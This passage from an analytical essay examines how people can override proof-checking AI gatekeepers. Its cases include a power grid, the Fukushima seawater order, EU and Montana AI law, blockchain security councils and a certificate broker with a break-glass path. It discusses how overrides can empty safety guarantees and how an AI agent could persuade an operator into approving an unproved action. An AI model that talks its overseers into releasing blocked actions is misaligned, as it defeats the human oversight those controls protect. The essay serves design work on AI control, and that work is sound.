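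A second approver can be worth a delay, judging by the earlier example, in which 1 block in 100 was wrongful and a single operator was right in about 8% of overrides. If two such operators had to agree, and judged independently, they would override 81% of the wrongful blocks (90% of 90%) and 1% of the correct ones (10% of 10%). About 45% of their overrides would then be right. For the overrides to do more good than harm, the average harm prevented by a right one would only have to exceed 1.2 times the average harm caused by a wrong one, instead of 11 times. But the two operators would miss 19% of the wrongful blocks instead of 10%.

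These figures depend heavily on the two people judging independently. If both see the same screen and hear the same argument from the same AI agent, the second may agree with the first, and the share of correct overrides falls back towards 8%. An approver with a different source of information, such as a neighbouring control room's view of the line, would help more than a colleague at the next desk.

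### The seawater order at Fukushima

A second person can also be wrong, as managers and officials were at Fukushima on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. Workers were cooling Unit 1 with a fire engine, and the fresh water was running out. Around noon the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to switch to seawater. The president of the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), approved this, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*. A hydrogen explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses. At about 17:55 the industry minister used his legal powers to order TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater, and workers began pumping it in at 19:04.

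Prime Minister Kan was discussing the same question with advisers on the fifth floor of his office. He worried that seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. None of them knew the injection had begun. Officials in the basement had heard, but the news didn't get upstairs. Takekuro, a TEPCO representative at the meeting, phoned Yoshida with some of the prime minister's questions and learned that the water was already flowing. He asked Yoshida to stop because the discussion wasn't over. TEPCO's headquarters and an executive vice president told Yoshida by teleconference that the injection couldn't continue without the prime minister's approval.

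Yoshida thought the reactor would get steadily worse if they stopped injecting seawater, because nobody could say when they could restart. He called over the man in charge of the injection and told him, too quietly for the microphone, that he was about to order a stop and that the man should ignore it. Then he gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear, and the seawater kept flowing. Kan approved the injection soon afterwards, and at about 20:20 Yoshida announced that it was resuming. The earlier injection was recorded as a test run.

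*Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (The Japan Times, 2011) reported that some people criticised Yoshida for acting alone, while others said he had kept the crisis from getting worse. He seems to have been right. His superiors ordered the stop because an approval was missing, and they did not claim that the seawater was dangerous. The minister had also already ordered the injection, so the company was suspending something it was legally required to do.

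Yoshida's case does not show that the person on the scene is usually right. He and other managers, including those at headquarters, had wrongly thought the condenser was running, and the investigators blame that mistake for the late start on releasing pressure from the containment. It is also uncertain how much his disobedience helped, since much of the fuel had already melted.

A clear chain of command would not have solved the problem either. Under the NRC's reading of its rule, senior managers make the emergency decision when they are available, and TEPCO's were on the teleconference. A gatekeeper with the same arrangement would have given the decision to people who knew less.

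Yoshida's secrecy also created a risk. For most of an hour, headquarters and government officials believed that no water was going into the reactor, on an evening when the government was expanding the evacuation zone. Nobody seems to have made a bad decision because of this, but they could have. Grid operators in neighbouring regions would face a similar risk if one of them overrode a gatekeeper without telling the others.

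The case only partly resembles overriding a gatekeeper because no machine blocked anything. Headquarters ordered a stop, and Yoshida disregarded it. If a gatekeeper had controlled the pumps, whispering to a colleague would not have worked.

### What AI law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee an AI system classed as high-risk must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build in measures that allow this, or identify measures for the organisation that uses the system to put in place, but only "as appropriate and proportionate".

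These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

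The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into the separate machinery rules, with effect from August 2028. A gatekeeper on a factory robot might therefore come under different override rules from one on a power grid.

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan. Legislators deleted both requirements before the governor signed the bill in April. The enacted section, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), only requires a deployer to develop a reasonable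 risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this requirement.

Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* still lists the law as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", although that duty was deleted. The duty concerned only shutdowns and would not have let anyone force through a blocked action.

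### Does a duty to allow overrides cover a gatekeeper?

The Act's drafters seem to have pictured a person restraining or correcting an AI system. Overriding a gatekeeper frees an AI system from a restraint, so it isn't obvious that Article 14 requires an override. Courts haven't had a chance to settle the question because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

The answer depends largely on what counts as the AI system. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a proof checker, which applies fixed logical rules, probably isn't one by itself. If so, the Act covers only the agent, whose output is a proposal to reconnect 60 megawatts. A person who lets the gatekeeper's refusal stand has disregarded that proposal, and Article 14 does not give them a right to have it carried out.

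A gatekeeper that relies on machine learning, such as to build its world model or search for proofs, is harder to exclude from the AI Act. The Act's definition of a safety component, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes components of AI systems as well as of products, and the Act treats AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. Orrick says the amendments narrowed this definition to focus on preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety, which is a gatekeeper's purpose. If the gatekeeper is a high-risk system, its refusal looks like an output that an overseer must be able to override or reverse.

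A provider could argue against this on two grounds. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks, and an override that releases an unproved action may increase them. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" could also allow a block with no override where people are likely to judge badly. Both arguments would be weak for a system without a safe resting state, where a block can also kill people.

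The valley's operators could probably satisfy Article 14 without releasing anything the agent proposed. If they can open and close the switches by hand, they can reverse the result of a refusal. The electrical risk is the same either way, but the agent gains no new freedom, and a single key press can't start a long series of unproved steps. This seems better than an override button wherever people can still run the system, but it fails if the system is too fast or too complicated for them.

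How easy an override should be to reach is also debatable. One commentary, *EU AI Act human oversight*, argues that an override requiring escalation to a second team doesn't satisfy the Act because people won't use it. That is reasonable advice for rejecting an AI's output, but a small extra step is useful when releasing a blocked action. In one setting, the Act itself requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before a deployer acts on it. This requirement may not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

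### Who should hold the power?

None of these laws specifies who may override a gatekeeper, so a designer has to choose. The plausible candidates are the operator, the deploying company, the gatekeeper's developer, a regulator and a standing panel.

The operator is the only one of them who can act within seconds, and often has evidence that the world model lacks, such as the wind reading in the valley. But the operator is also the person the agent talks to, and the one most tempted to override for convenience, as people did with the Therac-25 and the drug cabinet at Vanderbilt. An operator should therefore be able to override only one named action at a time.

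A manager at the deploying company can usually join within minutes and doesn't have to hear the agent's case, but the manager's incentives are worse. Critics accused TEPCO of hesitating to inject seawater because it could ruin the reactor. In TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater*, the company replied that cooling was urgent and that seawater was the only option once fresh water ran out. Whoever was right, a company will often lose money from one choice while the public faces the danger from the other. A company manager is therefore a reasonable second approver but a poor sole one, unless the manager works outside the part of the business that loses money from a block.

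The developer knows best why a proof failed. It could tell the operator whether the search ran out of time or found a specific way for the line to fail, which may be the most useful fact for the decision. But it knows little about conditions in the valley, and a developer with the power to override gatekeepers at hundreds of sites would be an attractive target for an attacker. If it also built the agent, it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. The developer should probably advise the operator but have no power to override the gatekeeper.

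A regulator is more independent but is rarely at the site. By the time of the seawater dispute, the government's safety inspectors had left the plant, and the regulator's officials in Tokyo were getting only fragments of information. Regulators are better at setting the terms beforehand and granting slower exceptions, like the NRC's enforcement discretion. Governments may still reserve powers for themselves. According to eCFR, a separate American rule lets plants depart from their licences in a national security emergency that Congress or the President has established. This exception is more a matter of political authority than of safety engineering.

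A panel of engineers, local representatives and outside experts would take the longest to convene, but it can judge how much each group's risk should count, a part of the specification that a proof can't justify. It is therefore best suited to amending the specification and to deciding in advance which kinds of block an operator may override.

The operator and a company manager together seem the best choice to set aside a safety rule when there are minutes to spare. When there aren't, it seems best to let the operator act alone, but only in cases on a fixed list. The evidence for this is thin and comes from industries where no AI was arguing for the exception.

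Such an arrangement also needs a rule for disagreement. The natural rule for releasing a blocked action is that both people must agree. Stopping is normally the cautious choice, so either person can usually be allowed to order a stop alone. Where stopping is unsafe, a stop should also require agreement. If one person's order had been enough, Yoshida's superiors would have stopped the seawater. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand, for each system, whether stopping is safe.

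## What happens when people can overrule a machine that checks proofs? The case of blockchains

Some blockchain networks hold users' money in programs that accept a result only with a machine-checked proof. Many of these networks also let a small group of people overrule the programs, and people have used this power several times since 2024. This arrangement is the closest working parallel to an AI gatekeeper with a human override.

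### How a rollup checks proofs

A blockchain is a record of payments and balances that many computers share, so that no single owner can alter it. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A *rollup* is a faster network that processes transactions on its own computers and posts the results to a larger blockchain, where a smart contract holds the users' deposits.

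A rollup's operators could post false balances and withdraw everybody's money if the contract didn't check what they post. In a zero-knowledge (ZK) rollup, the contract accepts new balances only with a cryptographic proof that they follow from the network's rules. This contract is very close to a gatekeeper, with the operator in the place of the AI system that searches for proofs. An optimistic rollup's contract instead accepts new balances unless somebody proves them wrong during a challenge period, often about a week.

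Many rollups also have a *security council*, a group whose members each hold a cryptographic key. If enough of them sign the same instruction, they can replace the contract's code, including the proof system. The council usually exists because a proof system is a large program, and a bug in it could let an attacker take every deposit. Its main purpose is therefore to undo what the proofs wrongly let through, but the same keys can also release what the proofs wrongly hold back, which is what the valley's operator wants to do.

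### Rating networks by who can overrule the proofs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested in 2022 rating rollups by how much they depend on trusted humans. L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors these networks, turned the idea into a scale in 2023. The table combines the rules in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) with the example council sizes in Buterin's *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025).

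| Stage | Who can overrule the proof system | Notice that users get before an unwanted upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A simple majority of the council, such as 4 of 7 | No minimum |
| 1 | At least 75% of the council, such as 6 of 8, with enough outsiders to block a vote | 7 days, unless the council itself makes the change |
| 2 | The council, but only for errors that the chain itself has detected | 30 days, except for repairing such errors |

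At Stage 2, an error justifies human intervention only if the chain can demonstrate it without relying on anyone's opinion. L2BEAT's example is Polygon zkEVM, a ZK rollup whose contracts enter an emergency mode if somebody submits two valid proofs of different results for the same transactions. Buterin adds that the council may then only choose between the competing results.

The stages do not measure how good the proofs are. L2BEAT warns that a team could easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 network, with an experimental proof system and no proper audit. When L2BEAT tightened its rules in mid-2025, only 26 of the 136 listed projects kept their classification, and only 8 had reached Stage 1, according to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*. Those figures are more than a year old.

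People in the field also disagree about where Stage 1 should end. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* explains that a minority of the council can still have an active role, such as preventing censorship of users' transactions. One proposal would require a Stage 1 network to keep working even if its council became permanently inactive. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on the forum of Starknet, another rollup, objected that this would remove most of the difference between Stages 1 and 2, and suggested a separate Stage 3 for "protection from a malicious security council". The distinction matters for gatekeepers too, because it is much harder to remove people a system needs every day than people it needs only in a crisis.

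### How many votes should an override need?

A council can go wrong by misusing its power or by failing to act when it should. Buterin assumes that each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", for example because a thief has the member's key. For simplicity, he assumes a broken member both signs the wrong thing and fails to sign the right one.

If each of eight members is independently broken with probability 0.1, the probability that exactly k are broken is C(8, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁸⁻ᵏ, where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. If an override needs six votes, at least six members must be broken to misuse it, which has a probability of about 0.002%. The council can't act if three or more are broken, since fewer than six sound members remain, and the probability of this is 3.8%. If an override needs only two votes, two broken members can misuse it.

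| Votes needed out of 8 | Broken members can misuse the power | Sound members can't use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 0.00007% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 57% |

Buterin uses this arithmetic to ask when a rollup should take power away from its council. Let q be the probability that the proof system fails. A Stage 0 network fails if at least four of its seven members are broken, which has a probability of 0.27% whatever q is. A Stage 2 network with a single proof system fails with probability q. A Stage 1 network fails if the proof system fails and the council can't correct it, or if six broken members force through a false result:

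probability of failure at Stage 1 = 0.0381 × q + 0.0000234

| Probability that the proof system fails (q) | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.002% | 0.001% |

Setting the formulas equal to each other shows that Stage 1 is safest when q is between about 0.0024% and 7%. Nobody can measure the chance of an undiscovered bug precisely, but under these assumptions a developer only needs to know whether it falls in this range. Buterin concludes that Stage 0 is almost never justified. He also thinks hurrying to Stage 2 is a mistake, especially if that takes effort away from improving the proof system.

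The six-vote rule does well partly because a rollup seldom needs its council. The council's 3.8% chance of being unable to act matters only when the proof system has already failed. If a gatekeeper often blocked safe and urgent actions, people would need to override it much more often, so the same 3.8% would do more harm, and a lower threshold might be better.

Buterin says the main objection he hears to Stage 1 is that six people may not sign quickly enough after a critical bug. He would let any one member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others assemble. With eight members, there is a 57% chance that at least one is broken and could delay withdrawals for no reason, but that does far less harm than a theft. This reasoning depends on delays doing little harm, which is often not true for electricity.

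### When the members fail together

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Buterin notes that members could collude, or that an attacker could coerce or hack all of them in the same way. He hopes including outsiders will reduce these risks, but doesn't expect it to eliminate them.

Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that a single event breaks all eight members at once, such as a flaw in the software they all use to sign. Otherwise they fail independently, at a rate slightly below 10%, which keeps each member's overall chance of being broken at 10%.

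| Rule | Misuse, independent failures | Misuse, with the common event | Can't act, independent failures | Can't act, with the common event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.002% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 of 8 | 18.7% | 16.9% | 0.00007% | 1.0% |

Under the six-vote rule, misuse becomes more than 400 times as likely, although no member is less reliable than before. Under the two-vote rule, the council is no longer nearly certain to be able to act. If the members always failed together, the council would act like one person, and under any voting rule it would be misused 10% of the time and unable to act 10% of the time.

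The common event also changes when to remove the council. Stage 2 becomes safer than Stage 1 once the proof system's chance of failure falls below about 1%, rather than 0.0024%. For an AI gatekeeper, a common event might be every approver reading the same misleading report from the agent.

### Two emergencies with no council

In June 2016, before security councils existed, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing the money for about four weeks, while Ethereum's users argued about what to do. On 20 July, most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

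Some users objected that the contract had done what its code allowed, and that nobody should rewrite the record because they disliked the result. They kept running the old software, and their version of the chain survives as Ethereum Classic. The DAO had no proof to overrule, and the change was closer to an amendment that each computer's owner could accept or reject. Those who disagreed could leave with a working copy of the system. The valley's residents couldn't, because they all depend on one power line.

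Delay can also do harm, as it did at Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. At the end of September 2021, a mistake in an update that its token holders had approved caused the service to start paying some users far too many of its COMP tokens. Nobody had the authority to stop the payments. Any change had to go through a proposal, a vote and a waiting period, which took about a week in all. Meanwhile, everyone could see the fault, and some people took advantage of it. Tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens went to people who hadn't earned them.

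The waiting period was meant to give users time to leave before a harmful change took effect, but it also delayed the repair. Compound needed someone who could order a stop, but not a group that could rewrite the whole contract. A narrow power to pause payments would probably have been enough.

### What the councils have done with the power

On 10 June 2024, OP Mainnet, the Optimism project's main rollup, began letting anyone challenge a false result with a fraud proof. After bugs were found, the project's foundation switched to a mode in which only it could post or challenge results. L2BEAT's *Stages update* dates the switch to 16 August, 67 days after the launch. In the terms used for the valley, this was a suspension. L2BEAT had judged that the mechanism met the Stage 1 standard because 10 of the 13 council members could still reverse a false result within the challenge period.

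Arbitrum One, another optimistic rollup, has a council of twelve, nine of whom must sign for it to act. The council has intervened at least three times in 2026, and none of these interventions was to correct an error in the proof system.

#### April 2026: moving a thief's money

On 18 April, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service whose rsETH token represents deposited ether. Some of the proceeds ended up at an address on Arbitrum. The council moved 30,766 ether from there to an address from which only a further governance action could release it. Its notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates the move to 11:26 pm on 21 April, US Eastern time. That date must be a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported the freeze 23 hours earlier. The freeze therefore came about two days after the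 theft.

Moving money from an address normally requires its private key, and the council didn't have the attackers' key. Instead, it upgraded the Ethereum contract that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender. It used the function to send a transfer order in the attackers' name, then restored the original code, all in one indivisible step.

The council briefly changed the rules about what counted as a genuine order, so it did not need to defeat the proof system. A correct proof of the network's new balances would have included the forged transfer. Briefly changing a gatekeeper's world model or specification would work the same way, and only a record of the change would show that anything unusual had happened.

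Most of those who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved. Aave Labs (2026), the company behind a lending service that the theft also affected, estimates that a change of this kind usually takes about 49 days, and the attackers were unlikely to wait that long. But several supporters were uneasy about the method. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the power to impersonate any address isn't limited to recovering stolen money. Others asked who could request such an action and what conditions would justify it, since the council had published no criteria. The law firm Travers Smith called the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial" in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

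A Stage 2 network would have had to let the thieves take the money, because their transactions were valid and so the chain had detected no error. The top rating therefore forbids the intervention that users praised most. Buterin's model leaves out this drawback of Stage 2 because it covers only failures of the proof system and the council.

#### The court order that followed

The freeze had a side effect that few people seem to have expected. Once the money was under the control of Arbitrum's token holders, other people could ask a court for it. On 1 May, lawyers served a restraining notice on the token holders' organisation, Arbitrum DAO, on behalf of clients who held judgments against North Korea of about $877 million before interest. They argued that the ether was North Korean property because hackers working for the state had stolen it. Opponents replied that stealing the ether didn't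 make it North Korea's property.

The token holders went ahead with a first, non-binding vote on returning the money to the victims. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported 90.96% support. Some delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, worried about personal liability, and at least one abstained because of the legal risk. On 8 May, a federal judge in New York allowed a binding vote to transfer the ether to Aave LLC, Aave Labs' American company. But yyctrader, in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, wrote that the freeze would follow the money to its new holder. The single-step action in April had led to a legal dispute that was still open weeks later.

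Participants disagreed about whether the episode set a precedent. One forum member had said in April that it set one affecting the network's neutrality. L2BEAT's governance team, which voted for the transfer, wrote in the thread on the release proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP*, that it set no precedent of outside legal pressure forcing a decision, since the court had permitted the vote without requiring it. That is true but incomplete, because the court's notice clearly limited the options. Another delegate asked for a standing policy on assets that the council freezes.

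#### May 2026: a repair with time to spare

The council's next action attracted much less attention. Somebody had found that anyone could send a message that would strip Arbitrum's bridge of its role in passing on upgrades that token holders had approved. No money was at risk, and the council could have restored the role afterwards. The council blocked that one message and left a full repair for a later upgrade, according to the notice of 24 May, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

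According to the notice, the council learned of the fault at 00:24 on 22 May and made the change at 18:50 on 24 May, about 66 hours later. The transaction was ready to sign only 40 minutes before the change, so collecting the signatures was quick. Reviewing the fault and preparing the fix took nearly all the time. That suggests the objection about slow signers is less serious than it looks, though the members had two days' warning. The council could safely take 66 hours because any attack would have spent seven days in a queue.

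#### October 2026: the same method again

At 00:08 UTC on 30 October, about six months after the KelpDAO freeze, the council moved assets that hackers had taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The assets were 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. Binance asked token holders to return them through a temporary upgrade like the one in April. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the 150 million the vote needed. A court in Abu Dhabi had issued an injunction that named the Arbitrum Foundation among the holders of frozen assets, so even a successful vote might not release them at once.

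Under the proposal, Binance would also pay the legal costs and liabilities of the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, which developed Arbitrum. This indemnity would have no limit on amount or duration, but would exclude fraud and wilful misconduct. Council members face legal risks and would be hard to recruit without protection. But if the party that gains from an intervention pays for that protection, the members have less reason to refuse the next one. An energy company could make a similar offer to whoever overrides its gatekeeper, so the protection would be better coming from a fund that gains nothing from the decision.

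### Where the comparison with a gatekeeper fails

A rollup's proof is about a computation, and the network's rules define exactly what a correct result is. The proof needs no model of the outside world, so it has no equivalent of wind speed or a wrong line rating. The valley's operator would often override because the model had left something out, and rollups offer almost no experience of overrides for that reason. KelpDAO's theft comes closest, because the chain treated the thieves as the rightful owners.

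For the same reason, the Stage 2 test doesn't carry over easily. It relies on two contradictory proofs, which can expose a bug in a proof system. If one verifier certifies the reconnection, a second contradicts it only by proving that the risk is above the limit, not by failing to find a proof. And if two flawless verifiers used the same wrong rating for the line, they would never contradict each other, so the test would miss the error.

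The losses were also only money, which people can pay back. The exchange promised to cover its customers' losses from the October hack, and the investors of 2016 could reclaim their ether. The harm from a blackout is often irreversible. There was also more time, since a rollup can hold a withdrawal for a week with little harm, while the hospital in the valley has fuel for forty minutes.

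## How can an override be built without emptying the guarantee?

When Arbitrum's council moved the stolen ether in April, it briefly changed which orders the network treated as genuine, and every proof stayed valid. An override can similarly empty a gatekeeper's guarantee while leaving its proofs valid. To prevent this, designers have to decide beforehand what the system will still guarantee once people can overrule it.

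### The guarantee with and without an override

A gatekeeper that nobody can override supports a strict claim about every executed action a:

Cert(a)

Here Cert(a) means that a has a valid proof certificate. If people can override the gatekeeper, the claim becomes weaker:

Cert(a) or Over(a)

Over(a) means that a valid human override covers a.

Even under the weaker claim, neither a bug nor a hijacked agent can put an unproved action onto the valley's grid unless a person authorises it. How much else the claim rules out depends on what counts as a valid override. If an operator can authorise "anything the agent proposes until further notice", the claim rules out nothing. If an override has to name one action, one state of the grid and a short period, only that action is exempt from proof.

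The main loss is the limit on total risk. Suppose each certified action has a probability of at most L of blacking out the valley. Over n actions, the probability of a blackout is at most n × L, whether or not the risks are independent. An agent that acts every five minutes takes 288 actions a day, so with L at one in 100,000, the daily risk is at most 0.29%, provided the world model is right. If an operator releases k unproved actions with risks r₁ to rₖ, the limit becomes:

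(n − k) × L + r₁ + … + rₖ

If nobody knows anything about r, it could be as high as 1, and a single override would make the limit useless. But the valley's verifier proved that the refused reconnection's risk was at most one in 2,000, so releasing it would raise the day's limit only from 0.29% to 0.34%.

Whenever a gatekeeper refuses an action, it should report the best bound it found. Designers could also set a ceiling, such as one in 1,000, above which nobody can release an action. Every executed action would then have a proof, either at the normal limit or at the ceiling. However, if a sensor has failed and the verifier can't prove any useful bound, the ceiling turns the override back into a hard stop.

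An override can also prevent later steps from being certified. Mehmood and colleagues' safety proof works because every step starts from a state with a known safe plan, and an override can leave the system in a state without one. With 460 megawatts on a line rated for 400, the verifier may be unable to certify routine steps that it would have passed an hour earlier. An operator who meant to override it once then has to do so repeatedly. To limit this, the gatekeeper could require proof before a release that the backup policy can bring the line back to 400 megawatts before it overheats. This may be much easier to prove than the safety of twenty minutes at 460, since a line takes some minutes to heat up.

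### A broker with a break-glass path

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a working prototype that combines mandatory certificates with a human override. The broker is a program that stands between AI agents and the cloud services they change, for example by opening a firewall port. A separate admission system examines each proposed change and signs a certificate if it approves. Agents have no credentials to make changes themselves, and the cloud services accept changes only from the broker.

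In He and Yu's running example, an agent wants to open a port to a range of internal addresses. The admission system checks the proposal against the company's firewall policy and signs a certificate for that change. When the agent asks for the change to go ahead, the broker makes eight checks:

1. The admission system really signed the certificate.
2. The request matches the certificate's operation, target and settings.
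3. The certificate hasn't expired.
4. The company hasn't changed its policy since the approval.
5. Nobody has revoked the certificate. The broker compares a number in the certificate with a global counter, so raising the counter cancels all earlier certificates at once.
6. The target hasn't changed too much since the approval.
7. Nobody has used the certificate before.
8. The cloud platform, or a proxy on the only path to it, can confine the change to what the certificate allows.

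If all eight checks succeed, the broker creates a temporary credential and makes the change. If somebody has dismantled that part of the network in the meantime, the sixth check fails and the port stays closed.

The broker fails closed. If it can't reach the revocation service, it assumes that the certificate has been cancelled. It keeps a copy of the counter for five seconds, so it blocks every change within about five seconds of a network fault. He and Yu tested their own prototype against nine kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each and simulated network faults, and no unauthorised change got through. But when they allowed no drift, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, some because of background edits to descriptions or labels.

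Because a network fault can block everything, He and Yu add a break-glass path. A certified operator signs an override request with an administrative key. The broker verifies the signature, checks that a separate emergency policy allows the change, executes it, raises an alert and writes a permanent record.

#### Does the theorem survive?

He and Yu prove that an untrusted agent can't cause a change unless the change matches a valid certificate and passes the broker's other checks. They argue that the break-glass path doesn't weaken this guarantee, because agents never hold the break-glass keys and an override isn't an autonomous change.

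The argument is correct, but it narrows the claim. The theorem covers only changes that an agent makes on its own authority, so it does not cover an override, which is a human's change. In the notation above, Cert(a) still holds for every action the agent executes alone, but the system as a whole satisfies only "Cert(a) or Over(a)".

The biggest gap is persuasion. He and Yu's proof covers an agent that goes around the broker, reuses an old certificate or asks for something different from what the admission system approved, but not one that convinces an operator to sign. Most people would say that an agent that did this had caused the change, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that it could be good at persuading people.

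He and Yu don't trust operators, since one might attempt a malicious override. But once an operator has a valid key, only the emergency policy restricts what that person can do, and He and Yu don't say what that policy should contain.

The override also runs through the broker, so it helps if the revocation service is down but not if the broker itself has failed, which He and Yu acknowledge would block every agent's changes. A second route around the broker would solve that problem but create a path on which nothing checks the emergency policy. None of the nine test scenarios involved an override, so there is no evidence yet about how it works in practice.

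#### How far it resembles a gatekeeper

As He and Yu say, the broker doesn't prove that a change is safe. If the admission system approves a harmful change, the broker will carry it out. That system may rely on policy rules or on a vote among AI validators, so its certificates are signed approvals, which are much weaker than proof certificates. The prototype also guards cloud infrastructure, which has no counterpart to a hot power line sagging into a tree.

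The eight checks are still useful for a physical gatekeeper because they don't depend on how the certificate was earned. A designer could treat an override as a certificate with a different signer and apply the same checks to it. The override would then work once, expire after a few minutes and lapse if the grid changed. Only the revocation check would need an exception, because the override is meant for emergencies that include losing contact with the revocation service.

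The platform may limit how narrow an override can be. The prototype's temporary credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, but at least 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud service. Other rules restrict what a credential can do if it remains valid after the action. A grid operator should still check whether an override for "one action" allows only one action on the equipment in use.

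### Six ways to build an override

The table compares six designs for the valley. The times are rough guesses.

| Design | Time to take effect | What can get through | What the proof still covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | Seconds | Anything the agent proposes until somebody restores the gatekeeper | Nothing |
| Expiring suspension | Seconds | Anything the agent proposes for, say, 20 minutes | Nothing until it expires |
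| Release of one action | Seconds, or about 15 minutes with a second approver | One named action | Every other action, if the gatekeeper can still certify from the new state |
| Pre-approved emergency actions | Seconds | Actions on a fixed list, in listed conditions | What engineers proved about each action beforehand |
| Pre-verified emergency specification | Seconds, plus the time to find a proof | Anything that meets looser limits | Every action, at a higher permitted risk |
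| Amendment and new proof | Half an hour to several hours | Anything the changed model allows | Every action, relative to the changed model |

Even with an expiry time, the number of unproved actions an agent can take during a suspension depends on how often it acts. In 20 minutes, an agent that acts every five minutes would take four unproved actions, but an agent that acts every second would take 1,200. If designers allow suspensions at all, they should limit the number of actions as well as the time.

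A list of pre-approved actions is probably the best choice for emergencies that engineers can foresee, because they have time to analyse each action properly and the operator only has to recognise the situation. But the list will be of little use in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

### The valley's emergency under three designs

Suppose the disconnected district contains the hospital whose generator has forty minutes of fuel, and the switches can't power the hospital without powering the rest of the district. Then the permitted alternative of swapping 2 megawatts is unavailable.

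#### Releasing the reconnection

The operator notes the cold wind, reaches the duty manager and explains the case. After about 15 minutes, both sign an override for this reconnection. It is valid for five minutes, and only while the load on the line before reconnection stays at or below 400 megawatts. The hospital has power again with more than 20 minutes of fuel left.

The override ends when the switch closes, but the 460 megawatts stay on the line. The backup policy is still running, and its rules treat an overloaded line as a reason to disconnect customers. Unless the designers made it account for overrides, it may cut off the hospital again within seconds. The release therefore needs more than a single key press. It has to specify how long the overload may last and what the backup should do in the meantime.

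#### Switching to an emergency specification

The designers have prepared a specification for a hospital without mains power. It raises the limit from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 for half an hour. When the operator declares the emergency, the gatekeeper approves the reconnection almost at once, without anyone having to judge the wind, because the existing bound of one in 2,000 meets the looser limit.

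But the looser limit also applies to everything else the agent proposes. If it takes six actions in that half hour, their combined risk could reach 0.6%, compared with 0.006% under the normal limit. The designers should therefore apply the looser limit only to actions that restore power to the hospital. They also need to make the mode hard to enter by mistake, since an agent could gain more freedom from a false declaration.

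#### Amending the model

The verifier's bound is too high because the model allows for still air. An engineer replaces that assumption with one that the wind will blow at 25 kilometres an hour or more along the whole line for the next thirty minutes. A colleague checks this against other wind readings, and the verifier searches again. If it finds a bound below one in 100,000, the reconnection goes ahead with an ordinary certificate and no override.

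If checking takes 20 minutes and the search takes 10, the operator has 10 minutes of fuel to spare. If the search takes twice as long, the generator stops. It would make sense to prepare a single release at the same time and use it if the proof is late.

The amendment has a less obvious danger. An instrument beside the control room is a poor guide to the wind in a sheltered bend of the valley. If the new assumption is false, every certificate that relies on it is worthless but still looks normal, whereas with a single release everyone at least knows which action has no proof. The wind assumption should therefore expire with the reading it came from.

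### When the emergency has broken the model

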